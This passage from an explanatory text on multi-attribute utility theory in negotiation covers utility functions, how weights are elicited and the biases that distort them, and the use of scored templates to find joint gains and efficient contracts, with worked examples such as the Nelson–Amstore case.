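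The theorem assumes that every combination of levels is possible. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* proves that two further conditions are needed when some combinations are impossible. This may matter less in a negotiation than it seems to, because a buyer can say how it would feel about two-week delivery at £100,000 even if no supplier would agree to it.

### What the constant *k* means

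Suppose a buyer orders a machine from one firm and the software that runs it from another, and cares only about when each arrives. An early machine with late software has a utility of 0.5, because staff can run the machine by hand. Early software with a late machine has a utility of 0.3, because staff can at least train on it. So *k*₁ = 0.5 and *k*₂ = 0.3. With two attributes the equation for *k* reduces to *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k* *k*₁*k*₂ = 1, which gives *k* = 0.2/0.15, or 1.33. The utility function is

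*u* = 0.5*u*₁ + 0.3*u*₂ + 0.2*u*₁*u*₂

One gamble gives an even chance that both deliveries are early or both are late, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Another gives an even chance that only the machine is early or only the software is, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. Each delivery has an even chance of being early in both gambles, so additive independence would require the buyer to be indifferent between them. This buyer prefers the first gamble because it brings the good results together.

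Different constants can reverse that preference.

| *k*₁ | *k*₂ | *k* | Even gamble on both early or both late | Even gamble on only one early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 (additive) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.57 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If the *k*ᵢ add up to less than 1, *k* is positive, and Abdellaoui and Gonzales, following Keeney and Raiffa, describe the attributes as complements. If they add up to more than 1, *k* lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes. For example, a buyer that orders the same part from two suppliers, and can keep its factory running with either delivery, would treat the deliveries as substitutes because it wants to avoid both failing.

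With three or more issues, the multiplicative form still has only one *k*, so it can't treat price and delivery as complements while treating delivery and warranty as substitutes. The multilinear form can, because it has a separate constant for every group of issues. It requires only that each single issue be utility independent of the rest. It could describe the buyer that tests parts when the warranty is short, whose trade-off between price and delivery changes with the warranty.

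This flexibility requires many constants, seven for three issues and 1,023 for ten. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem that used the multilinear form with three attributes. They asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it would be to land with different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with those his utility function implied, and considered the match satisfactory. For four or more attributes, Keeney regards the additive and multiplicative forms as the practical ones, and thinks they may be good approximations even where the conditions don't hold exactly.

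### How utility relates to value

Taking logarithms of the multiplicative formula turns the product into a sum with one term per issue. The sum equals ln(1 + *ku*), which rises with *u* if *k* is positive and falls if *k* is negative. Dividing it by ln(1 + *k*), which has the same sign as *k*, gives a score that rises with *u* in both cases and runs from 0 to 1. That score is an additive value function, *V* = ln(1 + *ku*)/ln(1 + *k*). Solving for *u* gives

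*u* = [(1 + *k*)^*V* − 1]/*k*

So utility is exponential in value when *k* is not zero. In the additive case, *u* = *V*.

Utility independence leaves only these two possibilities. It means that the certainty equivalent of the delivery gamble is six and a half weeks at every price. A lower price adds the same amount to the value of every possible outcome, so it must also add that amount to the value of the certainty equivalent. Among continuous increasing functions, only linear and exponential ones have this property.

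The weights and single-issue value functions therefore describe a buyer's trade-offs, and *k* describes its attitude to risk. If the buyer in the main example has *k* = −0.75, its utility function is *u* = (1 − 0.25^*V*)/0.75. A contract with every issue at the midpoint of its range has a value of 0.5 and a utility of 0.67. The buyer would find the delivery gamble about as good as certain delivery in six and a half weeks, and would pay about £2,200 extra to have the gamble's six-week average guaranteed.

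The constants *k*ᵢ differ from the weights. For this buyer, the constants are 0.67 for price, 0.57 for delivery and 0.17 for warranty, while the weights are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An analyst who read the *k*ᵢ as shares of the total score would get the trade-offs wrong.

Whether *k* measures a pure taste for risk depends on what *V* measures. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by its quality times the square root of its length. The logarithm of this product is an additive function that ranks lives of known quality and length in the same order, so either function could serve as *V*. If the person ranks gambles by the expected value of the product, they appear neutral towards risk when *V* is the product, but fond of risk when *V* is its logarithm.

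Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, recall a heated debate over whether utility is the same as strength of preference, and work out the conditions under which the two coincide. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* reports that functions built from people's choices among gambles behave differently from functions built from their judgements of strength of preference. Negotiators therefore have reason to ask about gambles directly, rather than assume that a carefully built value function shows how someone would choose among them.

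### What negotiators can leave out, and what they can't

When both parties are sure to get what they sign, they can safely compare contracts by additive score. Utility always rises with value, so a utility function would rank the contracts in the same order and give the same joint gains. Neither party needs to know its *k* for these comparisons.

The reservation value does depend on attitude to risk, because a BATNA is often a gamble. Suppose that if the talks fail, the buyer will look for another supplier, with an even chance of getting a contract that scores 0.9 or one that scores 0.1. Averaging the two scores gives a reservation value of 0.5. With *k* = −0.75, however, the buyer values the gamble only as much as a certain contract scoring 0.39. If it held out for 0.5, it would turn down a certain 0.45 and take a gamble that it likes less.

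Performance risk affects the contract itself. The supplier's offer of four weeks for £125,000 scores 0.54, against 0.5 for the contract in the middle of every range. If the supplier slipped to ten weeks, the offer would score only 0.24. If the buyer averaged the scores, it would accept the offer as long as the chance of slipping was below 12.5%. If it used its utility function instead, the limit would be a little over 10%. The two limits are close because the amounts at stake are modest, and for small risks the average score is often good enough. Scoring the promised four weeks as if they were certain would be a larger error.

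Risks can also be correlated. A supplier in financial trouble may deliver late and then fail to honour the warranty. An additive utility function gives the same expected utility whether or not these failures tend to coincide, but a buyer with a negative *k* should pay more to avoid the combination, or ask for a clause that shares the risk.

### The Allais objection

All of this relies on expected utility, which people violate in systematic ways. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain 100 million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people choose the chance of 500 million.

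No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing the certain 100 million implies that *u*(100) is greater than 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100), so 0.11*u*(100) is greater than 0.10*u*(500). Choosing the 500 million in the other problem implies the reverse inequality.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe work by McCord and de Neufville, who linked violations of expected utility to inconsistencies in the utility functions that analysts obtain. The higher the probability in an analyst's questions, the more cautious the resulting function looks. Two analysts who used different probabilities could therefore give the same buyer different advice.

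The prescriptive reply is to help people see the inconsistency and reconsider. An analyst can show the buyer that Allais's two problems differ only in what happens in 89% of cases, and that within each problem this part is the same for both options. Without it, both problems offer a choice between 100 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million. Someone who sees this may decide that one of the two choices was a mistake. Reconsidering also has a practical purpose, because a negotiator who gives advance instructions based on both choices may want to reverse one of them as soon as part of the uncertainty is resolved.

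But Allais thought that a sensible person could make both choices, because certainty has a value of its own. The prescriptive reply offers no further argument against a buyer who agrees with him after thinking it over.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales report a result by Miyamoto and Wakker that the additive and multiplicative forms remain valid even when people subjectively transform probabilities, for instance by treating a 1% chance as if it were larger. Under expected utility, *k*ᵢ equals the probability of getting the best contract at which the buyer is indifferent between a gamble on the best and worst contracts and the contract that is best only on issue *i*. If the buyer distorts probabilities, *k*ᵢ equals the distorted value of that probability, so the analyst has to measure the distortion too.

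## Getting the weights from people, and the errors that creep in

Unlike the buyer described so far, real people hesitate, change their minds and contradict themselves. Their weights depend partly on what they want and partly on how the questions are asked.

### An interview, step by step

Keeney (1975), in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, printed an early interview from energy planning, with comments on the purpose of the questions. The interview produced a utility function over eleven attributes, including deaths, sulphur dioxide, radioactive waste and electricity generated. Buehring, Foell and Keeney (1976), in *Energy/Environment Management*, cut the list to four attributes and interviewed five decision makers and energy or environment specialists from Wisconsin, East Germany and the Rhône-Alpes region of France. Each interview took two to three hours.

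Choosing the attributes already involves value judgements. Buehring and colleagues started from a computer model with more than a hundred kinds of impact, and combined all deaths into one figure. Some people would object that workers accept their risks in return for higher pay, while the public doesn't. Other attributes stood in for harms that nobody could measure. Tons of radioactive waste, for example, could represent whatever people feared from it in the distant future.

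The next step is to set a range for each attribute, which should cover what the alternatives might plausibly produce. For Wisconsin's electricity supply from 1970 to 2000, the ranges were 100 to 700 deaths, 5 to 80 million tons of sulphur dioxide, 0 to 200 metric tons of radioactive waste, and 0.5 to 3 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity.

The analyst then tests independence, for instance by asking whether the trade-off between deaths and electricity would change if there were more waste. People often reply that they can't say, because "it depends on" something. Buehring and colleagues treat this reply as useful, because if the trade-off depends on who is dying, how and when, the list of attributes may be incomplete.

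The analyst draws the curve for a single attribute by asking about gambles. One question offered a choice between 1.5 trillion kilowatt-hours for certain and an even chance of 1.1 or 2.1 trillion. The gamble averages 1.6 trillion, so a person who refuses it gives up some electricity on average to avoid the risk. One of the five, individual D, thought that about 1.5 trillion was ideal and 3 trillion was too much, so an analyst who assumed that more electricity was always better would have drawn D's curve wrongly.

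The analyst finds the weights by asking questions about two attributes at once. Suppose policy C yields 2 trillion kilowatt-hours and causes 500 deaths, while policy D yields 1.4 trillion and causes 250, with everything else equal. Someone who chooses policy D is willing to give up at least 600 billion kilowatt-hours to prevent 250 deaths, or 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours for each death prevented. To find the most they would give up, the analyst changes the figures until the person finds the two policies equally good. Buehring and colleagues say that people are often uncomfortable at first with questions that put a value on life, but eventually accept that such decisions require an answer.

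Swing weighting is a quicker method for a contract. The buyer imagines a contract with every issue at its worst level and picks the one issue it would most like to move to its best level. It picks price, which gets 100 points. It then judges that moving delivery from worst to best would be worth 80% as much, and moving warranty from worst to best 20% as much. Dividing 100, 80 and 20 by their total gives the weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

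Finally, the analyst checks the answers for consistency, either by asking some of the questions in a different form or by working out what the answers imply for a new pair of alternatives and asking whether the person agrees. Buehring and colleagues had to adjust all five functions at this stage and ran out of time before resolving every inconsistency.

### What five people wanted

Three of the five had multiplicative utility functions and two had additive ones, so their constants *k*ᵢ are not directly comparable. The relation between utility and value converts each constant into a comparable weight, ln(1 + *k* *k*ᵢ)/ln(1 + *k*). Individual A had a constant for deaths of 0.30 and a *k* of 13.8, while individual E had a constant of 0.61 and an additive function. After conversion, A and E gave deaths the same weight, although A's constant was about half of E's.

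| | Deaths | Sulphur dioxide | Radioactive waste | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Individual C's weight of zero on waste means only that C saw no difference worth counting between 0 and 200 tons. A larger amount could still matter to C.

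Buehring and colleagues used the functions to score four policies. All five people ranked three of them in the same order, even though their weights differed a good deal. A mostly nuclear supply scored highest, followed by a mostly coal supply with good pollution control, and then a plan to bring low-sulphur coal from distant mines, which had an expected toll of 680 deaths. The fourth policy, which also relied mostly on coal but generated about a quarter less electricity, came last for C and first for B, D and E. For A, B and E, however, its score was within 0.02 of the nuclear policy's. Two or three hours of questions were enough to reject the distant-mines plan, but differences as small as 0.02 could easily disappear in a second interview.

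### Do the functions match people's choices?

One way to test a person's utility function is to use it to predict choices that the person then makes unaided. Yntema and Klem ran this test with Air Force pilots in *Telling a Computer how to Evaluate Multidimensional Situations* (1965). The pilots chose between landings that varied in cloud ceiling from 100 to 5,000 feet, in visibility from a quarter of a mile to five miles, and in remaining fuel from 15 to 250 gallons.

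Yntema and Klem were satisfied with how well the functions matched each pilot's forty choices, but how much this shows depends on how hard the pairs were. If one landing has a higher ceiling, better visibility and more fuel than the other, any sensible function will rate it higher. Only pairs that require a trade-off can test the weights. The experiment also compared each pilot's function only with that pilot's own choices. If the pilots all underestimated the danger of low fuel, their functions would too, and would still match their choices.

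The evidence from the Cambridge Hospital is weaker. In *Illustrated Procedure for Assessing Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1972), the analyst first checks the general structure of the preferences, then uses it to reduce the number of questions. This worked smoothly with the nurse who ordered the blood, but Keeney himself judged that the function represented her preferences reasonably well. He suspected from this and later interviews that willingness to think hard about consequences mattered more than a quantitative education.

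Keeney's survey of applications also describes a study in which Krischer used a questionnaire to obtain utility functions from 89 clinicians and 30 parents of children with cleft lip and palate. The attributes were the cost of treatment and its effects on speech, hearing and appearance. The functions differed little among the clinicians, or between the clinicians and the parents, so Krischer used one representative function to compare treatments. Such agreement would help a negotiator acting for a large group, but an analyst who uses a questionnaire is less likely than one who interviews people to notice that they have understood a question differently.

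### Weights for diplomats

American negotiators tried similar methods in the 1970s. In *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, Raiffa describes how consultants interviewed members of the American team in the Panama Canal talks in 1974. The Americans supplied weights for their own side and estimated Panama's. Analysts did related work for American negotiators on military bases in the Philippines and, in 1978, on international standards for oil tankers.

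In the Panama negotiations, the American weights deserve more trust than the estimates of Panama's weights, because the Americans could revise their own weights when an implication looked wrong, and only the Panamanians could have corrected the estimates of theirs. But even the American weights came from people speaking for a government whose departments might have disagreed with them.

It is also hard to tell how much such an analysis changes a decision. Keeney worked with Raiffa and Richard de Neufville on a plan for Mexico City's airports, and they obtained a utility function from the country's director of airports. Keeney says the work, including a second model that covered political effects and prestige, had a major impact on what the Ministry of Public Works recommended to the president, but he couldn't tell how much it influenced the final decision.

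### Ranges and headings

Asking people directly how important each attribute is can lead to two errors. People adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute changes, and they give an objective more total weight when it appears under several headings. Psychologists have observed both errors in experiments, and both can occur on the same form.

Suppose a form for the buyer lists delivery on two lines: production time, from one to seven weeks, and shipping time, from one to three weeks. The total still runs from two weeks to ten. A buyer that values every week at £4,000 should divide 100 points like this:

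| | Range | Consistent points | Hasty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £40,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Production time | 6 weeks | 30 | 30 |
| Shipping time | 2 weeks | 10 | 20 |
| Warranty | 2 years | 10 | 10 |

The hasty answers give delivery as a whole 50 points instead of 40, although they look reasonable because each heading gets a decent share. A thousand pounds is worth one point, a week of production five points and a week of shipping ten. So the buyer would pay £5,000 to save a week in the factory and £10,000 to save a week at sea, even though a week's delay in either makes the goods equally late.

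Energy planners could split deaths in the same way. Buehring and colleagues imagine separate attributes for workers' illnesses, workers' accidents and the health of the public, each divided again by period. There may be good reasons to treat these deaths differently. But if the total weight on deaths rises after the split, the analyst should find out whether the person has learned something or is only responding to a longer list of attributes.

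Swing questions help because they include the range. "Would you rather cut production from seven weeks to one, or shipping from three weeks to one?" is much clearer than "Which matters more, production or shipping?" Converting the points back into pounds per week is another quick check, and would have made the hasty answers obvious immediately.

### Agents who misread their instructions

An interviewer usually has no independent record of a person's preferences to check the answers against. Experiments with Inspire, an online negotiation support system, provide one. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems* (Wachowicz and Roszkowska, 2018) describes a case in which one participant represents a musician and another an entertainment company. They negotiate the number of promotional concerts, the number of songs, the royalties and a signing bonus, which can be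 combined into 240 possible contracts. Each participant receives the represented party's preferences in words and as a bar chart, then assigns points to the issues and possible settlements. The researchers can measure the bars and calculate how far the participant's points differ from the points the bars imply.

They measure both ordinal accuracy, which is whether the agent ranks the items in the same order as the principal, and cardinal accuracy, which is how close the agent's points are to the principal's. Suppose the buyer's own scores for delivery in ten, six and two weeks are 0, 20 and 40, and its agent enters 0, 10 and 40. The order is right, but the agent values the move from ten weeks to six at £8,000, when the buyer would pay £16,000. If the supplier asked £12,000 for that change, the agent would refuse and the buyer would miss a £4,000 gain.

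In earlier Inspire experiments that Wachowicz and Roszkowska summarise, agents often failed to get even the order of preferences right, although they only had to copy them from a chart. These errors significantly affected the quality of their contracts. Later analyses found no conclusive link between the errors and the agents' motives or goals, so Wachowicz and Roszkowska suggest that poor number sense or weak mathematics may be the cause. Carelessness could also explain the errors, and a careless agent might also bargain badly for reasons unrelated to the scores.

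The errors can also mislead a mediator. Wachowicz and Roszkowska looked at the Nash bargaining solution, the contract that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their reservation values. In one example, the solution was seven concerts, 14 songs, a 2.5% royalty and $200,000 under the principals' true scores, but five concerts, 14 songs, a 2% royalty and $150,000 under their agents' scores. A mediator using the agents' scores would have recommended the wrong contract even with correct arithmetic. A language model that has learned a user's weights imperfectly could cause the same problem.

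### Other ways of asking

Inspire relies mainly on direct rating, in which people assign points themselves. Wachowicz, in *Negotiation and Arbitration Support with Analytic Hierarchical Process*, gives the example of an employee who divides 100 points among salary (50), holiday (30) and life insurance (20). The best settlement on each issue gets all of that issue's points and the worst gets none. A salary of 6,000 zlotys scores 50 and 5,000 scores 40, while 25 days of holiday score 10 and 20 days score 0. Both differences are worth 10 points, so the employee should be willing to exchange the last 1,000 zlotys for five more days off. Such scores are easy to use, but Wachowicz thinks assigning them can seem vague and artificial to people who have never done it.

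The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) replaces the points with comparisons. For each pair of issues, the person rates how much more important one is than the other, on a nine-point verbal scale from equal to extreme importance. They then compare the possible settlements within each issue in the same way. Software turns the words into ratios, calculates the weights and reports a consistency ratio, which measures how well the comparisons agree with each other. For example, if price is twice as important as delivery, and delivery is three times as important as warranty, then price should be six times as important as warranty.

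People may find the words easier, but the scale is coarse. The buyer's price weight is 1.25 times its delivery weight, and the scale has only whole numbers, so the nearest ratios are 1 and 2. Suppose the buyer correctly says that price is five times as important as warranty, and delivery four times as important as warranty. The true value of a week is £4,000, but the resulting weights put it at about £4,600 if the buyer calls price and delivery equal, and at about £2,900 if it chooses 2. The buyer must also keep the ranges in mind unprompted, because it is again comparing the importance of issues.

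AHP usually gives the worst settlement on an issue a positive score, because the person has said how many times worse it is than the best one. If salary has 50 points and the lowest salary scores 10, moving from the lowest salary to the highest gains only 40 points. Wachowicz keeps these scores because negotiators can use them to say that one offer is twice as good as another. But a negotiator who thought the move gained all 50 points would concede too much on other issues to get the highest salary.

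In holistic methods, the negotiator compares whole contracts. In MARS (Measuring Attractiveness near Reference Solutions), these contracts are ideal on every issue but one, and the negotiator describes in words how much better one is than another. An algorithm then infers the points from these descriptions. The negotiator never has to state a weight, and the comparisons resemble choosing between two offers in a negotiation.

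Wachowicz and Roszkowska compared direct rating with a combination of MARS and UTASTAR, an algorithm that fits scores to a person's ranking of example contracts. The average quality of the recommended contracts didn't differ significantly, but direct rating identified the true Nash solution in more of the negotiations. The comparison is weak evidence on whether people would make fewer mistakes if they judged whole contracts themselves, because the researchers simulated the holistic scores from preferences that the agents had already declared.

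Even swaps avoid abstract points. Wachowicz (2007), in *Even Swaps Method for Developing Assessment Capabilities of E-Negotiation System*, applies them to a buyer comparing four offers. With a traditional points system, offer 1 scores 70 and offer 4 scores 60. He then expresses every difference as a price adjustment.

| | Offer 1 | Offer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $45 |
| Payment due | after 10 days | after 60 days |
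| Delivery | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Returns accepted | above 5% spoilage | above 2% spoilage |
| Adjusted price | $46 | $45.50 |

Offer 4 now comes out ahead. Most of the adjustment to offer 1 is $5 for having to pay 50 days sooner, which assumes that each day is worth the same. Wachowicz points out that a buyer who would have put the money in a one-month deposit might value the 50 days at only $3. The adjusted price of offer 1 would then be $44, and it would come out ahead again. The example is invented, but it shows that a $2 change in one answer can reverse a choice, and that different methods can rank the same offers differently. The disputed answer is at least easy to find when adjustments are made in money, because each amount is tied to a specific answer in a way that a ten-point difference in scores is not.

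### Do the questions create the preferences?

A deeper objection is that a buyer who values a week at £2,900 or £4,600, depending on which word it picks from a list, may have had no definite value for a week until somebody asked. On this view, buyers construct their preferences during the interview, and the analyst helps create what the interview was supposed to measure.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that surveys asking people how much they would pay for an environmental improvement make unrealistic demands on their thinking. They accept that people construct their preferences, and see this as a reason to construct them carefully. They therefore propose a survey built on multi-attribute utility theory, which would help people work out their values one part at a time.

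Keeney and Raiffa meant careful questions to help people form their preferences, not to uncover a finished utility function already in their heads. Keeney says that the process lets a decision maker "get his preferences straight". He and his colleagues in the energy study also describe how this might happen. Someone may put a high weight on sulphur dioxide because they know of damage that the others haven't heard about. Once they explain it, the others may have a reason to change their own weights. At least one person in the study changed some answers after reflection and discussion.

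This is a good answer to the charge that changing preferences are worthless, but it doesn't justify every change. Learning about damage from pollution is a reason to revise a weight, unlike seeing delivery listed on two lines instead of one. An analyst can tell justified changes from unjustified ones by asking about the same trade-off in different ways and showing the person any conflicting answers. If the person can say which answer was mistaken and why, the questioning has helped. If they just stick with whichever answer they gave last, the analyst has only a range of possible weights, though that is often enough to judge an offer.

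Bell and colleagues concede that bringing in an analyst may itself bias the outcome. In a negotiation, the bias may also serve somebody's interests. The parties often agree on a common list of issues and possible settlements before each scores it privately, and whoever drafts the list chooses the ranges and headings. A supplier that can deliver quickly could list production, shipping and installation times separately, which could lead the buyer to give speed more weight and pay more for it.

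## Scoring a contract and finding joint gains

Raiffa calls the shared list of issues and possible settlements a template. Once a party has assigned its own points to every settlement, it has a scored template and can calculate a score for any proposed contract.

### Building and scoring the template

Raiffa divides the preparation into three phases. First, each party works alone on its interests and alternatives and gathers information about the other side. Then the parties meet informally and, if a deal looks promising, agree on exactly what they have to decide and write the template, perhaps through a joint subcommittee. Finally, each party scores the template in confidence. Listing a settlement in the template doesn't commit anyone to it, so the supplier can agree to list a three-year warranty without offering one.

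*Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* (Thiessen and McMahon, 2000) describes software called One Accord that follows much the same steps. In the paper's invented example, a state environmental agency wants a paper mill to stop polluting a river. Each side has made a complete proposal, and a facilitator helps them replace the two with one draft agreement that has blanks for everything still in dispute, such as the type of scrubber, the amount of liability insurance and the number of months the mill must close. Both sides can accept this draft because each still hopes to fill in the blanks its own way.

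*Structuring and Analyzing Values for Multiple-Issue Negotiations* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1991) applies the analysis of values to contracts with several issues. In Raiffa's later book, a party first ranks the settlements within each issue and compares the issues in words, and only then assigns numbers. If an additive score is appropriate, the points for a settlement are the issue's weight multiplied by the settlement's value.

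| Issue | Settlement | Buyer's points | Supplier's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £100,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | £120,000 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| | £140,000 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Delivery | 2 weeks | 0.40 | 0 |
| | 6 weeks | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| | 10 weeks | 0 | 0.10 |
| Warranty | 1 year | 0 | 0.30 |
| | 2 years | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| | 3 years | 0.10 | 0 |

A party scores a contract by adding up its points for the settlement on each issue. In a real negotiation, each party would see only its own column of points.

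### From the BATNA to a reservation value

A party can score its BATNA with the same template. Suppose another firm has offered the buyer the same goods for £128,000, with delivery in five weeks and a one-year warranty. That offer scores 0.15 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.4, so the buyer's reservation value is 0.4. The supplier has another customer who would pay £120,000 for delivery in ten weeks with a three-year warranty. That deal scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 for the supplier, so its reservation value is also 0.4.

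In Thiessen and McMahon's example, a paper mill scores the result it expects in court as a package of terms, then considers any settlement with a higher total, even if some of the terms are worse than it expects from the court. By the same test, the buyer should accept a contract at £135,000 with delivery in two weeks and a one-year warranty, which scores 0.46.

If the buyer trusts the rival less, it should work out what discount would make up for this, then add that amount to the rival's price when scoring the offer.

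### A better package than the middle

The contract in the middle of every range scores 0.50 for both parties. It beats both BATNAs, so they could reasonably sign it. If they instead keep the price at £120,000, cut delivery to two weeks and shorten the warranty to one year, the buyer scores 0.25 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.65 and the supplier scores 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.60.

Delivery four weeks sooner is worth £16,000 to the buyer and costs the supplier about £3,300. The shorter warranty saves the supplier £10,000 and costs the buyer £4,000. Together, the two changes leave the buyer £12,000 better off and the supplier about £6,700 better off, with no change in price.

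The parties could have found this package without exact weights if the buyer had said that it cared more about delivery than warranty, and the supplier had said the opposite. Raiffa recommends sharing such qualitative information with a cooperative partner, then settling each issue in favour of the side that cares more about it. The parties need numbers to work out how much each side gains and whether they could do better still.

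### Ranking issues by the ratio of the weights

The efficient frontier is the set of score pairs that efficient contracts produce. With additive scores and linear values, the parties can find it by dividing the buyer's weight on each issue by the supplier's. This ratio is how many points the buyer gains for each point the supplier gives up on that issue.

The procedure starts from the supplier's ideal contract (£140,000, ten weeks and one year). It then changes the issues to the buyer's preferred settlements, beginning with the issue that has the highest ratio.

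| Change | Buyer's weight | Supplier's weight | Ratio | Buyer's score | Supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0 | 1 |
| Delivery to 2 weeks | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Price to £100,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Warranty to 3 years | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The four score pairs are the corners of the frontier, and straight lines join them. On the line from (0.4, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.3), delivery takes two weeks, the warranty lasts one year and only the price varies. The £120,000 package lies on this line, so no change to it would produce a joint gain.

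The middle contract shows why the order matters. Cutting delivery from six weeks to two raises the buyer's score by 0.2 and lowers the supplier's by 0.05. Raising the price by about £3,300 restores the supplier's 0.05 and lowers the buyer's score by only 0.04. The buyer ends up 0.16 ahead and the supplier is no worse off. A trade like this is possible whenever an issue with a higher ratio can still move towards the buyer and an issue with a lower ratio can still move towards the supplier. An efficient contract leaves no such trade, so at most one issue can be between its extremes. The middle contract is so wasteful because all three of its issues are between their extremes.

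The same result follows from maximising a weighted total of the two scores, with a weight of λ on the buyer's score and 1 − λ on the supplier's. Because both scores are sums with one term per issue, the analyst can settle each issue separately. An issue should go the buyer's way if the ratio of the buyer's weight on it to the supplier's exceeds (1 − λ)/λ. When λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and only delivery goes to the buyer. When λ is 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.67 and price goes to the buyer too. Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore moves the issues to the buyer one by one, starting with the highest ratio.

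With ten issues and five possible settlements on each, this lets the analyst rank 40 steps between settlements instead of scoring almost ten million contracts.

The method depends on additive scores. For the buyer that tests parts when the warranty is short, the value of faster delivery depends on the warranty, so delivery has no single ratio to rank. The analyst then has to compare combinations of settlements, which can become a hard search problem when there are many issues.

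A pay negotiation used in an MIT OpenCourseWare course applies the ratio rule to money. A team called the Sharks is hiring Jessie, who must receive at least $2.1 million in value. Each $1 million of salary is worth $950,000 to Jessie. Each unit of another item costs the Sharks $100,000 and is worth $600,000 to Jessie. Paying Jessie's minimum entirely in salary would cost the Sharks about $2.2 million, whereas 3.5 units of the other item would cost $350,000. In this method, which the course calls "dealing off the top", the Sharks start with their best deal and then look first for the issue where Jessie gains the most relative to what it costs them.

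### Nelson and Amstore

Raiffa's main case for joint analysis is a negotiation between Nelson and Amstore. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignment #4* describes a version taught at MIT, in which a store equipment manufacturer negotiates with a large retailer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Base Survey* (2011), which students fill in beforehand, lists the template of five prices from $10.0 to $12.0, a basic or an enhanced design, seven completion times from 20 to 26, and a choice of which firm does the installation. These make 5 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 140 possible contracts.

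The survey also asks each student to construct two different proposals that their own side would score within a point of each other. This is good practice for a negotiator, who can then offer the other side a choice between the two while giving up at most a point.

Raiffa compiles all 140 contracts, plots the two parties' scores for each, and picks out the efficient ones. He then finds the efficient frontier more directly using critical ratios. The points below are invented to show how this works when values aren't linear. Suppose Amstore wants a low price, the enhanced design, early completion and installation by Nelson, and Nelson wants the opposite. Each firm has 100 points. Amstore badly wants to avoid the latest completion times but cares little about the earliest ones, while each further speed-up costs Nelson more than the last.

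| Step in Amstore's favour | Amstore gains | Nelson loses | Ratio | Amstore's total | Nelson's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0 | 100 |
| Completion from 26 to 24 | 18 | 4 | 4.5 | 18 | 96 |
| Enhanced design | 20 | 10 | 2 | 38 | 86 |
| Completion from 24 to 22 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 50 | 76 |
| Price from $12.0 to $10.0 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 90 | 36 |
| Installation by Nelson | 8 | 20 | 0.4 | 98 | 16 |
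| Completion from 22 to 20 | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 100 | 0 |

Completion time now appears in three places in the ranking. The parties should make the first speed-up early in the ranking and the last one after every other change. Completion stays at 22 along most of the frontier, so compromise on a single issue can be efficient when both sides care most about avoiding their own worst settlement. If a later step on an issue had a higher ratio than an earlier one, the analyst would merge the two and rank them as a single step.

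When settlements come in fixed steps, the ranking can miss some efficient contracts. Suppose completion at 23 scores halfway between completion at 24 and at 22. A contract with completion at 23, the basic design, the top price and installation by Amstore then gives Amstore 24 points and Nelson 91. This contract is efficient, because none of the other 139 is at least as good for both firms and better for one. But a lottery with a 70% chance of the contract worth (18, 96) and a 30% chance of the one worth (38, 86) gives expected scores of 24 and 93, which is better for Nelson and no worse for Amstore. Raiffa calls contracts that even a lottery can't improve on "extreme-efficient", and ranking by the ratios finds these contracts. Few firms would sign a lottery, so an analyst working with a short list should also check the remaining contracts.

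### How often negotiators miss the frontier

Raiffa gave student negotiators a scored template and an exact reservation value, and was surprised by how much their final contracts varied. MIT OpenCourseWare warns students that the frontier is hard to reach, although someone with both sides' confidential information can compute it efficiently.

Kersten and Noronha collect similar results in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*. In one experiment, only 10% of 90 pairs reached an efficient compromise. In another, six professionals, some of whom negotiated for a living, failed to reach efficient contracts more often than not. Students who used negotiation support software often failed to reach them too.

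Counting efficient contracts exaggerates the problem, because a pair that misses the frontier by one point counts the same as a pair that misses it by thirty. The size of the loss matters more. Thiessen and McMahon cite a Cornell University study in which software similar to theirs brought each party an average gain of 16%. Thiessen was president of the company that sold One Accord, so that figure needs some caution. Still, negotiators can easily lose about that much. In the running example, splitting every issue down the middle wastes about £18,700 on an order worth £120,000.

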